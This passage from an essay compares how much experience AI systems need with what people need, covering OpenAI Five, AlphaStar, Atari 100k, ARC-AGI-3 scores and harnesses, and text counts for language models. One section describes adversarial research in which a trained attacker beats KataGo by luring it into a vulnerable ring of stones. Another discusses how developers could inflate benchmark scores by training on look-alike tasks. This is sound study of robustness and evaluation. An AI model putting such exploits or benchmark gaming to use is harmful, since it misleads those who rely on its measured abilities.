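OpenAI ran the games at about half normal speed because its machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. In the product N × v × s × q, this halved the speed v and slightly more than doubled the number of copies N. At half speed, 250 years of play a day would require roughly 180,000 simultaneous games.

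Someone who played Dota 2 for ten hours a day over ten years would gather about four years of game time. OpenAI Five used about 10,000 times as much, so its sample efficiency was very poor. OpenAI later trained a second version, Rerun, with the final settings from the start. Rerun used about a fifth of the computing power and beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. If its experience shrank in the same proportion, it used about 2,000 times as much as the human player. Much of the original experience was used while the researchers were still learning how to train the system.

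People as a group, however, had more Dota experience than OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues report that an average of 500,000 to 1 million people were playing at any moment between 2013 and 2019, which amounts to 3 to 6 million player-years. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play, with ten heroes in each game, come to about 450,000 player-years. People practised perhaps ten times as much and still lost, because no player could absorb more than a tiny share of what the others had experienced. This is good evidence for the part of the scale claim that concerns sharing, since OpenAI Five became superhuman with less experience by combining it in one network.

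### The matches against people

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, partly to see whether inventive opponents could exploit it. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so at least some won more than once.

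The program had advantages and restrictions that make the result less general than it sounds. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the matches excluded a few items that let players control several units at once. It bought items according to handwritten rules. OpenAI rewarded it for intermediate achievements, such as collecting resources, because winning alone was too rare a signal. It received all the visible information at every timestep, while a person has to click around the map to find it. Its average reaction time of 217 milliseconds was close to the typical human figure of 250, so reflexes alone are unlikely to explain the wins.

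### Eight times the experience, two and a half times the speed

Berner and colleagues also measured how much extra parallel practice helps. They trained scaled-down systems that differed only in batch size, the amount of experience used for each weight update. Larger batches required proportionally more machines to play games and more processors to learn from them. They then compared how many successive versions of the network each run needed to reach the same skill level.

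Increasing the batch size eightfold, from about 123,000 timesteps to 983,000, made training only about 2.5 times as fast, so the larger run used about 3.2 times as much experience to reach the same skill.

The likely reason is Steinhardt's critical batch size, beyond which extra games add little to a single update. The network has to play with its new weights before each further update, so playing eight times as many games per update cannot replace eight successive updates.

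If the same relationship held more widely, ten times as many copies would make learning about 2.8 times as fast. The product for the fleet in the earlier model would then rise from 25 to about 69, instead of 250. That extrapolation may be too pessimistic, because the experiment covered only about the first week of training and the researchers did not adjust the learning rate for each batch size. They also saw the gain increase as skill rose, and suggest that it may become closer to proportional later, when the problem is harder.

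In the same experiments, learning slowed significantly when the training data came from a network about eight versions old, a lag of only a few minutes of training. Using each piece of data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the system from learning to play competently. OpenAI Five therefore needed a constant supply of fresh games. Not every method does, since QZero learned from a large store of old positions.

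### AlphaStar's head start from human games

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human StarCraft II games, which by one estimate contained about 18 years of play, and then practised through self-play for an estimated 13,300 years. DeepMind reported that it reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. People can become competitive in well under a year.

| System | Experience | Basis of the figure |
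|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million games | DeepMind's count |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million games | DeepMind's count |
| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years | OpenAI's estimate |
| AlphaStar, human games | About 18 years | Estimate |
| AlphaStar, self-play | About 13,300 years | Estimate |

The human games made up about a seven-hundredth of AlphaStar's total, but they showed the program sensible strategies that random play might take a very long time to find. DeepMind also fed statistics from human games into the later training, which steered what the program chose to build.

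AlphaStar also shows how developers can create variety among copies that would otherwise play alike. DeepMind trained a league of different agents, so a main agent played against near-copies of itself and against agents trained specifically to find and exploit its weaknesses. In Henrich's model, learners must make different guesses. The league was an engineered substitute for the differences that arise naturally in human populations.

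### Why the practice was free

The Go system trained on 29 million games and the Dota 2 system on 45,000 years of play, more than any person could fit into a lifetime. Scale is therefore essential to explaining their skill. With the same methods but only one human lifetime of practice, they would probably have been poor players.

The games, however, have two features that most human work lacks. A computer can simulate Go exactly, so the program can try any move and get the position that follows. The rules also provide a perfect verifier, a procedure that determines reliably and with little computation whether an attempt succeeded. Repeated attempts with a verifier matter in mathematics too, but business plans and medical treatments have no scoring rule that a computer can apply a million times overnight.

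Berner and colleagues include this condition in their prediction. They expect their method to solve any two-team game of pure competition that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. For Dota 2, playing the practice games already took months and most of the project's hardware budget. About 30% of the budget went on running the games, another 30% on choosing moves in them, and roughly 30% on learning.

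DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, did not need to know a game's rules in advance. It learned its own model of the game and used it to plan. EfficientZero later used a related approach to learn Atari video games from little play. Both still learned from games that kept score, so neither removes the need for a reliable signal of success.

### A losing strategy for superhuman Go programs

By 2022 the free program KataGo, which builds on AlphaZero's method, could beat any professional in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They had it play repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo's network, keeping whatever worked. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

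The attacker wins mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones around a group of the attacker's stones, rather than by playing Go well. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all those stones at once. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of their games, without help from a computer. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had not trained against.

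KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated many times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks still used rings of stones.

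This failure seems to come from which games KataGo played rather than how many. It had played many millions, while a person can understand the danger to a ring after seeing a few examples. Self-play concentrates on positions that strong players reach, and two strong copies rarely build and surround such rings. Another million similar games would add little, which is the problem of a low s in the earlier model. The defence tests suggest that suitable examples aren't enough either, since KataGo learned to handle particular attacks without reliably recognising the general danger.

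Search may contribute to the problem. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero's network sometimes chose a winning move while predicting a loss from the same position. Without search, it played considerably worse. The researchers argue that search makes exploration easier but allows the network to rely on rules that don't generalise. Search can correct such a network's mistakes in familiar positions, but the network can still fail in unfamiliar ones, such as those Wang and colleagues produced. Training the network to keep its move and outcome predictions consistent made it play much better without search.

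The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because nobody has trained a program on millions of games against one professional whose memory is wiped after each game. Such a search might find human weaknesses too. But a professional who lost to the ring strategy would study the game and watch for it next time, while KataGo's network stays the same until its developers retrain it. The programs have far more experience than people and still generalise worse from it, which strongly supports the individual-capability claim on this point.

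### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Research on chess suggests that these networks do more than store responses to familiar positions, although the ring strategy might suggest otherwise. Silver and colleagues had already found that AlphaZero discovered the twelve most common human openings by itself. It played 100 games against Stockfish from each opening and lost only 24 of the 1,200, so its skill was not confined to a few lines it preferred.

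In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas uncommon in human games. They kept the ideas that a second network could learn from example positions, since those were more likely to be teachable. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the ideas and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better when they attempted new positions afterwards.

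With only four participants, the study can't establish how large or lasting the benefit is, and it tested whether they could solve selected positions, not whether they won more games. It does suggest that AlphaZero's practice produced ideas general enough for a person to apply to new positions. The grandmasters picked up these ideas from a small set of examples. Their years of chess knowledge made the examples much more informative, but AlphaZero had first developed the ideas over tens of millions of games.

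## Atari and ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game from few actions

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five could practise for as long as their developers were willing to pay for it. Other tests come closer to measuring a single learner because they allow only a small amount of experience with each game, so extra copies can't make up for slow learning. On Atari 100k, a program gets about two hours with each of 26 old video games. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in games it has never seen, without instructions, and counts every action it takes.

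### Two hours of Atari

Lukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced Atari 100k in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019). A program sees the screen and the score, and can take 100,000 actions in each game. Each action lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the total is about 1 hour and 50 minutes of play. Researchers then compare the program's score with a person's:

human-normalised score = (program − random play) / (person − random play)

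A program that scores 0 plays no better than random button presses, and one that scores 1 matches the person. The human scores come from a 2015 DeepMind study in which a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, roughly as long as the program had.

DQN, the program in that DeepMind study, trained on about 38 days of play per game, roughly 500 times the Atari 100k allowance. By 2021 EfficientZero came close to DQN's results within the allowance. Shengjie Wang and colleagues improved on it in *EfficientZero V2* (2024), which reports a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. Their program beat the tester in 15 of the 26 games.

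The median is the better guide, because a few games inflate the mean. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the program scored about 400 points to the tester's 30. That is a normalised score of nearly 14, which alone adds about 0.5 to the mean. EfficientZero V2 is far behind people on games that need long exploration. In Private Eye, where the player has to search a city for clues and stolen goods, the tester scored almost 70,000 points and the program about 100. Random exploration rarely earns enough points there for a program to learn what to look for.

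Even so, a 500-fold cut in the required experience is a large improvement in a single learner, and it came from better methods rather than more copies. Sample efficiency on Atari has clearly improved since 2015, although Patel doubts that AI's sample efficiency overall has improved much in recent years.

### Practice inside a learned model

DQN learns directly which actions tend to raise the score. EfficientZero V2 uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program first trains a network, called a model, to predict what will happen in the game after a given action and whether the score will change. The program can then practise inside the model without playing the real game.

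Dreamer, a family of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, shows the method in its simplest form:

1. The program plays the real game for a while and stores what happened.
2. It trains its model to predict each stored moment from the one before it and the action taken. The model works with a compact summary of the screen instead of every pixel.
3. Starting from stored moments, it uses the model to imagine short continuations of about 15 steps. It then adjusts its choices to favour actions that lead to high predicted rewards.
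4. It returns to the real game with these improved choices and gathers new data.

If a program revisits each stored moment 100 times and simulates 15 steps each time, its 100,000 real actions yield 150 million simulated ones, or about 115 days of play. The third version of Dreamer used this kind of practice to become the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human players. Collecting a diamond takes a long series of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe.

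EfficientZero uses a tree search like AlphaZero's, but with a learned model of the game instead of the exact rules. It is also trained to predict a summary of the next screen, so it learns from every frame, even when the score doesn't change. This helps a great deal in games where points are rare.

Unlike real experience, this practice adds no new facts about the game, since all of the model's predictions derive from the same 100,000 real actions. If the program has never seen a door open, it has no evidence about what is behind that door, which helps explain the result in Private Eye. AlphaZero's games against itself do give correct information about where a line of play leads, because a simulator applies the true rules. Practice inside a learned model can repeat the model's mistakes, and a program may come to rely on a move that works only in the model.

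Imagined practice is therefore like a person thinking about a game between turns. A fair count of all self-made practice would include both imagined practice and the tester's thinking, but nobody measured the thinking. When real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous, the number of real actions matters more than the total amount of practice. For example, a robot that learns from two hours of contact with the world and a month of computation is useful in many places where a month of contact would be impractical.

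### How much do people already know?

DeepMind's tester came to Atari knowing what ladders, keys and enemies look like. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and fetches a key to open a door. People finished it in under 2 minutes.

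The researchers then changed the pictures but kept the underlying game the same. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the familiar items, so players couldn't tell by looking what each one was for. Other versions made objects hard to distinguish from the background, or made things that behaved alike look different. When the researchers hid all of these cues at once, people took over 20 minutes. General expectations were especially important, such as expecting a scene to contain distinct objects and similar-looking things to behave in similar ways.

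A reinforcement-learning program needed about four million actions, or some 37 hours, to learn the original game. People learned it more than 1,000 times faster when it had its familiar cues. Without those cues, they were only about 100 times faster than the program had been on the original game. So roughly a factor of ten of people's advantage in this game came from priors that the researchers could remove.

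The remaining factor of 100 may reflect a better method of learning, as Sutskever believes, but some of it may come from priors that changing the pictures couldn't remove. Players still knew that a game has a goal and that pressing the same key usually has the same effect. The experiment used only one game and a program from 2018, so the exact factors may not apply elsewhere.

### Intelligence as the efficiency of learning

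The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain it by adding training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, for tasks on which the system reaches a required level of skill,

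intelligence = average of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty increases as a task differs more from what the system has seen before. Under this definition, a Go program that needs millions of games would get little credit, however well it plays, and much less than someone who works out a new kind of puzzle from three examples.

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker works out a rule from a few example pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. In that year's competition, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on the private puzzles (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

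The history of these puzzles provides some evidence for the individual-capability claim. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 as developers increased training data and computing power. Scores rose when models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. More text from more people was not enough without a change in how an individual system worked through a problem.

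According to the same paper, human reasoning, unlike a model's, is not bound by domain knowledge. The results from Dubey and colleagues suggest this is only partly true, since people became at least ten times slower without cues they had learned elsewhere.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still puzzles with 135 small games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them and keeps the other 110 private. Each game has several levels and takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions give no advantage.

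In ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize's designers tried to limit the prior knowledge that helps to basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and agents with goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green meaning "go".

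To check that people could solve the games, ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played. ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the statement doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all.

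An action is anything that affects the game, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Reasoning, internal tool calls and discarded ideas don't count, for people or machines. The designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts, although tutorial levels can be easier. Some programs still made progress before the launch by searching widely. The winner of a preview competition scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions changed the screen.

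### The scoring formula

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that a system completes, the basic formula is

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human figure is close to the median among people who completed that level on their first attempt. If four or five people finished, ARC Prize uses the third-lowest action count. The system scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

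If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, a system that also needs 20 gets full credit, one that needs 40 gets (20/40)² = 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 4%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system after about five times the human number of actions, so a stopped system loses at most about 4% of the credit for that level.

Later levels count for more. In the paper's example of a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, for a total of 15. A system might match the human baseline on levels 1 to 3, take twice as many actions on level 4 and fail level 5. Its score for the game would be

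(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 7/15, or about 47%

A system that beats the baseline on a level can earn a small bonus, which offsets inefficiency on other levels. The paper describes the size of this bonus inconsistently. Its text limits a level's score to 115%, but its equation limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow about 132%. The score for a whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the maximum is 100%. A perfect score therefore means that a system reached human efficiency overall, but it doesn't measure how far the system exceeded it.

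Because failed levels score zero, an average person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scores about 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the standard is high, but it based the estimate on ARC Prize's logs of human play.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

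When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50% under the scoring in the paper's April revision. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Test set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Launch version |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not stated |
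| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
| September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | Not stated |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

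The figures from Claude Sonnet 5.5 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Models from three companies had scored above 97% by 10 November, so the rise doesn't depend on one developer or one unusual test.

The early failures had little to do with reading the screen. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model had begun to process the screen as objects and systems rather than as pictures, as its predecessor had. It succeeded on early levels but still committed to a wrong intermediate goal. By then ARC Prize had also changed its default prompt to invite models to carry notes between turns, so the March scores are hard to compare with later ones.

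Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the previous ARC-AGI-3 record in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten, and that the testers had time to test only one level of reasoning effort. The model translated tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

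### What a model remembers between moves

A language model needs a harness, the software that shows it each frame, passes its chosen action to the game and determines what it can remember. Most of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes from the difference in harness. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long, which is called compaction.

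In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on how much of its earlier work stayed in context. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

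The effect on Astra was similar. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, with costs rounded here to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

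Astra's best scores in the two harnesses came at different levels of reasoning effort, but at maximum effort, switching only the harness from Standard to the adapter raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Under the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, reasoning effort made little difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none.

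TNW also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still an eightfold increase in about eight weeks.

The adapter seems the better measure of what Astra can learn, because a person who forgot all their reasoning after each move would also do badly, and people who use these models in OpenAI's products get the version that remembers. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. The adapter's advantage comes from one system's memory of its own game, so it doesn't involve sharing among copies.

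Chollet told The Decoder that such settings are fair if they are general-purpose, the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3, and it offers them to all its customers. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. An experiment with a harness from Duke University shows why. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The harness contained strategies that suited some games, so part of the intelligence behind the higher score came from its designers.

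### The case that single systems now learn quickly

These results appear to be strong evidence of better individual learning. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in a single attempt at each game and without the millions of practice games that AlphaGo Zero needed. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, and wide random search would use far too many actions to score well.

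ARC Prize's description of Astra's play also resembles model-based learning. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. EfficientZero V2 builds its model by adjusting a network's weights over 100,000 actions, but Astra could write its model down after far fewer because it already had the concepts and language to do so.

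Some support comes from outside the benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's Codex tool, beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. However, the model had probably read a lot about the original Slay the Spire, which weakens the evidence.

The best models now learn these small games in about as many actions as people do, so Sutskever's remark of November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people needs updating for this kind of task. But the games are short, show everything except their rules, and clearly signal when a level is complete. The results don't show that the same models would learn an unfamiliar job, where progress may be hard to recognise for months.

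Good results on the older puzzles also don't guarantee good results on the games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61.3% and 2.82%. Finding a rule in a few given examples is evidently a different skill from deciding what to try next, and only some models have learned both.

### Uncounted reasoning

Measuring efficiency in actions leaves out the computation between them. A model could evaluate thousands of possibilities before pressing a key, much as Dreamer trains on imagined play, and ARC Prize would count one action. The high scores could therefore reflect fast computation as well as efficient learning.

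Judging by cost, the machines do seem to use a lot of computing power. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 a game. Astra therefore cost more than 16 times as much per game as a person, though price is an imperfect measure of thought.

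The score doesn't count the time people spend thinking between moves either. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, and the testers could spend that time however they liked. Astra also scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, which suggests that long private deliberation explains only a small part of the result, although the model could still work through a problem in the text of its replies. The objection therefore seems to limit what the score means without accounting for the result. ARC-AGI-3 measures how much a system learns from each action, and measuring how much it learns from each unit of computation would require a different test.

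### Pooled experience in new forms

Systems can also share what they learn about the games. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, August 2026) describes agents that compete on the public games and learn from one another. One agent, using GPT-5.6, won all 183 levels. Another, using the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42% after reading manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written. These are the developer's own results on games that anyone can study, so they are weak evidence about learning from scratch. But they do show how experience can pass between different models through written instructions, without merging weights.

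A developer could pool experience less visibly by training a model on large numbers of similar games. In the process *ARC-AGI-3* describes, a model generates new tasks in the style of a benchmark and attempts them. A verifier identifies the correct solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that produced them. The cycle can repeat over millions of tasks, until the model has practised on so many variations that a supposedly new task requires little new learning.

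The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, whether by accident or design. When Google's Gemini 3 was tested, its reasoning used ARC's number codes for colours, although nobody had given it those codes. It had apparently seen a good deal of ARC material during training, but this doesn't show how much familiarity with the format raised its score.

Developers could do the same with ARC-AGI-3. The 25 public games show its style, and a computer can run such simple games at more than 1,000 frames a second. If thousands of copies practised on invented games and one set of weights was trained on the results, an AI that seemed to learn a private game in 30 actions would be drawing on experience from many other games. In the earlier model, such practice would have a large N × v, and its value would depend on s, the share that remains useful in a new game.

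ARC Prize tries to keep s low. It designed the private games to use different mechanics from the public ones and aims to exclude systems prepared specially for the benchmark. But it can't inspect everything in a developer's training data. Either a general improvement in reasoning or a new supply of practice games could produce such a sudden rise.

A model trained on invented games might memorise a large collection of mechanics and recognise them when they reappear. Practice on enough different games might instead teach it a general method for exploring and testing ideas. It would then be a better learner, even though it became one through pooled experience. People may have acquired some of their learning ability in a similar way, through evolution and childhood.

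Chollet's definition puts priors and experience in the denominator for this reason, but ARC-AGI-3's score counts only the actions within each game. The score can show that a finished model learns quickly from those actions, but not how much experience the developer needed to produce it, or whether that experience came from a few similar games or a vast range of other work.

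## Language models and children: how much text each needs

Language models learn mostly from text, so researchers can count that text and compare it with the amount of language a child hears.

Recordings of young children suggest that they hear a few million words a year from adults, which would come to tens of millions by age 12. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, rounds the figure to 100 million words by age 13. Patel, in his June 2026 essay, assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour and arrives at roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Published figures for some open models fall at the lower end of that range:

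| Learner | Tokens of language | Multiple of Patel's adult |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age 13 | About 130 million (100 million words) | 0.7 |
| Adult | About 200 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 180,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 |

Patel says language models train on close to a million times as much text as a child receives, but if a child receives about 200 million tokens, that would require a model trained on about 200 trillion. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the factor is 50,000. A factor of 100,000 is a reasonable working figure.

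This factor overstates the difference in sample efficiency, because sample efficiency compares learners at the same level of skill. The essayist Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a weak language model from 2024 knows far more, across more fields, than any individual person. The much older GPT-2 seemed to predict the next word better than people can. People still generalise more reliably and make fewer baffling mistakes. Nobody knows how much text a model would need to learn only what an 18-year-old knows.

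Gwern also argues that neural networks learn about as well as people in narrower, like-for-like comparisons. His examples include training on child-sized datasets such as BabyLM's and learning an unknown language from a book. He also compares AlphaZero's games with all the games human professionals have ever played, though that sets one program against a whole profession. If he is right, the puzzle is why networks that do well on small tasks need so much text to become generally capable. The order of the text doesn't seem to explain it, since BabyLM entrants who arranged theirs as a curriculum gained little.

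### Patel's case that data drives progress

Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example, partly because of how companies now train them. In reinforcement learning, companies train a model on its own attempts that a verifier accepts. Patel regards this as a way of turning computing power into data. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

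The process works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so companies also pay experts for examples. Patel cites job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write solutions, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. The industry supplying this material earns billions of dollars a year.

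Patel also cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A rival can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't see the training tricks its developer used. He infers that data must matter more than the tricks, since otherwise catching up would be harder.

The spending on experts is good evidence that current models need a lot of data for each skill. The inference from open models is weaker, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers benefits from whatever made that model strong, including better learning methods. Researchers also publish their methods and change employers. Companies have a strong incentive to make reinforcement learning more sample-efficient, but they publish no figures showing whether they have succeeded.

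Patel's most telling comparison is between a trained programmer and a pre-trained model. The programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but Patel says the model needs the equivalent. This is true of skills that training stores in the weights. Within a single session, however, a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, or pick up a new notation from one example. The weights don't change, so the model loses what it learned when the session ends, and making that learning permanent still takes a lot of data.

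### Could evolution have done the pre-training?

A common objection to comparing a child with a language model is that evolution prepared the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while the model started with random weights. On this view, pre-training only makes up for the evolution the model didn't have.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to store the results of pre-training. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs take up about 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Genes can't specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the brain must set most of them during life.

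Evolution could still have supplied the brain's overall layout, the rules by which its connections change, and the drives that make some experiences rewarding. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested to Patel that the measures of error and reward were evolution's most important discovery. AI developers also begin with a fairly short program, found through decades of research, that specifies a network's structure and how to train it. Evolution therefore resembles AI research more than pre-training, a view Patel shares, and counting it as the child's training data would be misleading.

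A short program can nevertheless give a learner a useful start. In a 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a network on about 160 million tokens of moving patterns before showing it any language. Each pattern followed a different randomly chosen rule, which the network had to infer to predict what came next. Afterwards the network learned ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. Training on the patterns first also helped more than training on web text first, even with ten times as many tokens of web text. Because the patterns contained no language, a small genome might also prepare a brain to learn language without storing any. But the measured gain is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

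### Counting what children see

Children also learn from sight, sound, touch and movement, which a count of words leaves out. In a 2024 lecture, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a child receives by age four. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, for a total of 1.15 petabytes. Ten trillion tokens of text at 2 bytes each come to 20 terabytes, so the child would have received about 57 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

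His figure for each fibre is probably about eight times too high. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so a second eye may add only about 20% more information. With these corrections, a child has received about 300 terabytes by age 12. That is about four times as much as the largest open training sets, which now hold about 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes. The ratio rises to 15 if the text is compressed to its information content, but the visual signal could also be compressed much further, since one moment usually looks much like the next.

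That redundancy makes any such total hard to interpret. Gwern notes that attempts to measure the information in an image or a sound usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or thousand tokens. Patel estimates a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the gap between a person and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens shrinks to a factor of 100. But many frontier models also train on images and video, which a fair comparison would have to count too.

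People born blind provide a better test than either total, because they have the same general intelligence as everyone else even though vision probably accounts for more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, though a child raised by fluent signers has a full language from the start. These cases make it unlikely that the volume of sensory data explains human intelligence. They don't show that a person could learn from words alone, because blind and deaf people still touch, move and deal with other people.

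Children can also choose what to learn next, while a model in pre-training gets whatever text its developers collected. In theory, a learner that asks for the information it lacks needs far fewer examples. Gwern doubts that this explains why children need so much less text than models, since children often watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random. His observations are informal, and adults who study a subject deliberately may gain much more from choosing what to learn.

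### The limit on what a bigger network can save

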